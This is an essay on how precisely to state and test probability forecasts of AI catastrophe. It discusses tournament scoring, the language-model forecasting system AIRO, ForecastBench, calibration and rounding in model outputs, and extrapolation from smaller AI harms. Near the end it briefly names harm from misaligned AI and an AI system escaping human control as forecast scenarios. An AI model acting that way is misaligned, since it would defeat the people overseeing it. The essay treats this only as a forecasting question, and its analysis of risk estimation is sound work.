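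The defenders of numerical estimates are right that words would be worse. On the official US intelligence scale, a 10% chance is "very unlikely" and a 25% chance is "unlikely". A newspaper could accurately report Hubinger's 10% as "AI is very unlikely to kill everyone within a decade", and many readers would find that reassuring. Axios describes the same belief by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. President Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff misunderstood each other in much the same way over the phrase "a fair chance".

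An estimate of "10%" is already round, so rounding it to the nearest ten changes nothing, which also weakens the complaint about false precision. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is even less exact, since it is compatible with six of the seven official US probability terms, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter complains that people who state only a lower bound anchor readers to the lowest reasonable number and leave them unaware of the real estimate. If anything, Hubinger's figure would have been more informative with an upper limit.

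Gold is right, though, that people can give such a number more authority than it has earned. Unlike weather forecasters, Hubinger can't point to thousands of past forecasts. But people also assume expertise when a senior researcher calls extinction "a serious possibility", and the vague wording gives them less to dispute. It is better to state the number and explain where it came from.

Valentine suggests saying that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced to choose. Valentine admits that other people usually drop these qualifications when they quote the number. Quoting a survey median avoids presenting a personal guess as expertise, but it leaves out what the speaker believes. Refusing to give a number while calling the risk "way, way too high" is honest but conveys hardly anything.

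### Stating how resilient a number is

Lewis proposes that forecasters mark a number as a guess more exactly by stating its resilience, meaning how much they would expect it to change after more thought or evidence. A 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads is resilient because more thought will hardly change it. But a few seconds with a search engine will move a 50% chance that it is still morning in an unfamiliar town almost to 0% or 100%, so that estimate is not resilient.

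A forecaster would write something like "a 12% chance of famine, but another five hours of work would probably move it by six points". Rounding to "about 10%" makes the number slightly worse and doesn't tell the reader how far more work might move it. Lewis also suggests that forecasters compare themselves with a better forecaster, for example by giving a range for what a panel of superforecasters would say. This method suits forecasts of AI extinction because nobody will ever learn what the right probability was.

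Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% but differ in how much they expect further research to change their estimate. One expects a month of research to leave it between 8% and 12%. The other thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the research would lower it to 1% and a one-in-four chance that it would raise it to 37%. The second person should still say 10% today, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 37% = 10%. If they had to act now, both would act on 10%. But the second has a much stronger reason to do the research first, and readers can't tell this from the 10% alone.

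A reader who gave equal weight to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration would be in a similar position. The reader's 10% estimate would fall to 0.12% or rise to 20% if they learned which group to trust. Neither group would have described its own estimate as that unstable. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could have said, correctly, that dozens of hours of work would change their estimates by about a fifth. Yet at least one of them must be badly wrong, so a forecast can be resilient without being accurate. Resilience may only mean that the forecaster has stopped finding the other side's arguments persuasive.

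People have sometimes given a rough lower bound and said how resilient it is. The same commenter on Carlsmith's report quotes a forecast that put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This format could suit AI catastrophe well because it separates the order of magnitude a forecaster would firmly defend from the one they merely find plausible. It would also need an upper bound, for the reason the commenter gives.

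Readers can also check statements of resilience fairly soon, whereas checking the catastrophe forecasts means waiting for a catastrophe or the end of the century. If a researcher says "10%, and I expect to be between 5% and 20% a year from now," readers can compare that range with the researcher's estimate a year later. If the researcher's estimates keep falling outside the stated ranges, readers will know to treat the next one as less settled than it sounds.

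## Whether scored AI forecasts and machine forecasters can fill the gap

It will be decades before anyone can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But the people who made such forecasts in 2022 also answered questions about the next few years, and some of those have now resolved. The most accurate forecasters did not tend to agree about catastrophe. If they had, readers would have a reason to prefer their estimates. Language models now forecast catastrophes too. Because a model can answer thousands of questions, it could allow a far better test of precision than any human tournament, though nobody appears to have run such a test.

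### How the 2022 forecasters did on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives four results on AI progress. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

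| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so together they are probably little stronger as evidence than one result. Even a factor of two or three is stronger evidence than a century without a catastrophe would provide for choosing between catastrophe forecasts of 0.12% and 20%.

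The experts' advantage did not extend to the whole tournament, where they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

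Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of always predicting no change would give human extinction a probability of zero and score well unless extinction happened, so success on such questions is little evidence of accuracy in forecasting extinction.

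The institute then compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the argument that low estimates are more credible because the people who best predicted others' answers, under the tournament's reciprocal scoring, also gave lower risks.

However, the comparison could have missed a modest link. With at most 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and luck strongly affects scores on 38 questions. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would fall to about 0.15 when measured using scores.

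More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

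For example, Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was bolder than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

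One of Todd's explanations is not having fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will forecast far too little progress.

Todd's review is less systematic than the tournament's scoring, because one writer chose which forecasts to include and most were best guesses of a quantity instead of probabilities. But in both reviews, forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd's forecast of AI revenue may turn out too high.

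When nearly all forecasters make the same error, their forecasts are miscalibrated, and extra digits can't fix that. Suppose forecasters give some AI milestones an 8% chance and others 12%, but these milestones happen 38% and 42% of the time, respectively. The four-point difference is real, so the digits carry information, and replacing both forecasts with 10% would worsen the average Brier score by 0.0004. But every forecast is also 30 points too low, which worsens the score by 0.09, or 225 times as much.

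Asking more people would not remove the error that forecasters share, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between them. Correcting the shared error means raising all the forecasts, and forecasters need resolved questions to work out by how much. By the end of 2025, Todd had enough resolved questions to make this adjustment.

There are no such questions for catastrophes, and it isn't obvious how far the correction applies to them. People whose benchmark forecasts were too low were about right on employment, so underestimating what AI can do need not mean underestimating the harm it will cause. However, the experts on the institute's 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe several times as likely. A reader who accepts that judgment and expects forecasters to keep underestimating progress has a reason to raise the catastrophe estimates, though the size of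 the increase would depend on an untested multiplier.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made entirely by language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the system, called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with no more than one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

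Each model forecasts a range of events, with deadlines from six months ahead to 2100. AIRO's headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' answers. The table compares the medians from 10 September 2026 with the answers that the institute's human experts gave to similar questions in May and June. In the table, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe, models | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, models | Any catastrophe, experts |
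|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's median, like the superforecasters' 2.13%, is the average of the middle two forecasts. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two must therefore add up to 12%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. They might be 5% and 7%, in which case no model forecast 6%.

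Averaging can also produce decimals. Forecasts of 12% and 12.5% average 12.25%, which rounds to the 12.3% in the table. Forecasts of 0.35% and 0.6% average 0.475%, which some programs would print as 0.47%. The models' actual forecasts may have been quite different from these examples, but a three-digit headline figure is no evidence that any model distinguished 12.3% from 12%.

The method of averaging matters more than these decimals. The ordinary mean of the four forecasts for 2050 is about 5.25%, and the geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is roughly 4.5%. The choice of models matters too. If a new model that forecast 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5%, even if nothing had happened in the world and the other models' forecasts had stayed the same. Since AIRO always uses the top models, its headline figure will sometimes move because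 a model has been replaced. Readers can check whether this has happened, because the dashboard also shows each model's forecast.

Using four models from two companies also does little to guard against shared error. The models were probably trained on much of the same text, including people's published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with one another or with the human experts is not independent confirmation.

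One part of AIRO will resolve soon, because the models also forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 10 March 2027, with a median of 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The ensemble's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. The March score will show whether the models underestimated AI progress as people did, but not whether 1.42 was the right factor.

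### What ForecastBench tests

The Forecasting Research Institute takes machine forecasts seriously mainly because of ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about real events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached parity.

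Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, where a program can easily look up past values. The others come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about a one-off event. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another test avoids the problem by using new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that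 luck could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Machines have become about as good as skilled people at this kind of question.

Forecasting an AI catastrophe differs from answering ForecastBench's questions, partly because ForecastBench gives human and machine forecasters a recent market price for each platform question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much that price helps, using the benchmark's index, on which always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

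Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. No comparable price exists for an AI catastrophe by 2050, so a model has to forecast without one, and the baseline models barely beat a coin toss at that. Stronger systems may need the price much less, but the benchmark's results don't show how much less.

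The probabilities also differ in size. Half of the platform questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters had to handle unlikely events. But telling 0.01% from 0.1% takes thousands of independent events with probabilities that low.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose a way to test machine estimates that nobody can score. They check whether the model accurately estimates similar quantities with known answers, and whether its estimates improve when it receives relevant evidence. In their main test, panels of simulated experts estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. With full information, the two leading models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks.

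This test is sensible, and failing it would be a good reason to ignore a model's estimates, but passing it supports much less precision than AIRO's figures display. The two models were still wrong by about five percentage points on average, an error that matters little for a success rate of 40% but is far too large for estimating a risk of 0.47%. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, the machine and human panels differed most on open-ended counts and distant dates, where the panels were also least certain.

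### Round numbers and unstable answers

Language models use round numbers at least as much as people do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of five and mostly between 80% and 100%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer quiz questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on only 79% of those.

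Dai and Wang then gave the models coarser scales. This is close to an experiment that the Good Judgment Project never ran, since everyone in it answered in percentages. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 meaning that confidence captures all the available information. Every model did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100, and worst with a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on the 0–100 scale.

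Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five percentage points, so asking these models to answer to the nearest percentage point did slight harm. Rounding a model's forecasts afterwards might not improve them, though, because the coarser scale changed the answers themselves. The finding also concerns confidence in quiz answers and may not hold for forecasts that a model has researched.

A model may have finer information than it writes down. Before it writes "95%", it assigns a probability to each possible digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over those digits. If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 70% and 8 with 30%, and the second is 5 with 80% and 0 with 20%, the average is 87 + 4 = 91%. This calculation treats the digits as independent, which they aren't quite. The model might never write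 "91%", but the paper reports that the distribution of digits carries useful information. So a digit that no forecaster stated can be meaningful, but someone has to test it against outcomes.

Models also give different answers when they forecast the same event again. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that single runs were very unstable, and they call averaging many runs essential for top performance. One run may miss an important article, another may start from the wrong base rate, and some of the variation is random. A single machine forecast of 12% therefore doesn't show how much the model's answer would change from run to run.

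Averaging runs reduces that noise but not a bias the runs share. Alur and colleagues found such a bias in their models, whose forecasts were too close to 50%, for example 60% when 85% would have been right. They corrected this with a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50%.

Such corrections change small probabilities by much larger factors than middling ones. Doubling the log-odds turns 60% into 69%, but it turns AIRO's 6% for 2050 into 0.4% and its 0.47% for 2030 into 0.002%. AIRO's models may not need any correction, and one that suits probabilities near 60% could be quite wrong near zero. Without resolved questions in that range, nobody can tell whether to apply a correction that would cut the 2030 estimate by a factor of about 200.

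Training can also leave very small probabilities untested. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model on resolved news questions, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. To keep the calculations stable, they treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. A model therefore gets the same reward for 0.01% as for 0.1%, so the training doesn't improve its choice between them.

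Their results are more encouraging about ordinary probabilities. They collected five forecasts on each of 965 new questions and used a statistical model to divide the errors into bias, lack of information and noise. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653 respectively, but the first drew on more information and the second was less noisy. The digits of a single forecast are more useful when the model is less noisy, and averaging several forecasts makes a noisy model's digits more useful.

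### The rounding test that machines make possible

None of these studies rounds a model's forecasts of real events and rescores them. No such test appears to have been published by early December 2026, although much of the data is public. Anyone can download the 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's platform questions that Dominus analysed.

A researcher could round these forecasts to bins of many widths, from one percentage point to fifty, and repeat the test in log-odds for the smallest probabilities. If a model's digits carry information, the loss in accuracy should grow roughly with the square of the bin width, as it did for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. Rounding to five-point steps should leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it if the model distinguishes only steps of that size.

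The 423,396 forecasts provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because hundreds of entries answered the same questions. About 3,200 platform questions had resolved, which is probably enough to detect the accuracy a calibrated forecaster loses by rounding to seven bins, but not to ten. The benchmark can therefore improve on the Good Judgment Project's 380 questions, but it is too small to confirm that differences of a single percentage point carry information. Running a model a thousand times on one question would measure the noise in its forecasts well, but would still give only one outcome to score them against.

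The market prices would complicate the test. If a model copies a price of 36% and rounding to 40% makes its score worse, the lost information came from the market. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. ForecastBench runs its baseline models both with and without the price, so a researcher could start with the forecasts made without it.

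A better experiment would use new questions. Researchers could ask the same model to answer with any percentage, with one of 21 steps, and with one of seven, and run each version many times on thousands of questions. A model can start afresh each time, whereas human volunteers would get tired and remember their earlier answers. The experiment would separate the effect of asking for precise numbers from the effect of rounding them later. It would also show how many digits of a machine's ordinary forecasts deserve attention, though not whether 0.47% is closer to the truth than 0.05%.

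### Smaller harms as a bridge

Forecasters could work towards predicting catastrophes by starting with smaller harms from AI, which do occur. AIRO includes forecasts of harm from cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI at several levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its human panel about financial losses from cybercrime. Researchers could score many of these forecasts within a year or two, especially at the lower levels of severity, provided someone can decide whether AI caused the harm.

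Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a serious AI incident by some date and a 2% chance that such an incident grows into a catastrophe, which makes 0.4% overall. A record of incidents would soon show whether forecasts like the 20% are calibrated, but it would take longer to test the 2%. If 50 serious incidents passed without a catastrophe, a 10% chance of escalation would look very unlikely, since it would produce such a run only 0.5% of the time, but a 2% chance would remain plausible, since it would produce one 36% of the time.

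Researchers could also extrapolate from the frequency of smaller harms to that of larger ones. For many kinds of disaster, the frequency of events falls by a roughly constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. A loss of 10% of humanity is about 8 million times as large as an event that kills 100 people. If frequency fell with the square root of the death toll (a power of 0.5), such a loss would be about 2,800 times rarer. If it fell with the power 0.6, the loss would be about 14,000 times rarer. An error of 0.1 in the power would therefore change the answer about fivefold, but that would still be a great improvement on estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

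The larger problem is that the pattern in smaller harms may not extend to catastrophes. A fraud or software failure that costs billions may have little in common with an AI system that escapes human control, and incidents involving today's models may be a poor guide to those of 2050. People who fear a sudden loss of control would not expect a series of growing disasters to come first. Smaller harms are therefore most useful for forecasting gradual dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases, where a larger event could plausibly be a worse version of one that has already happened.
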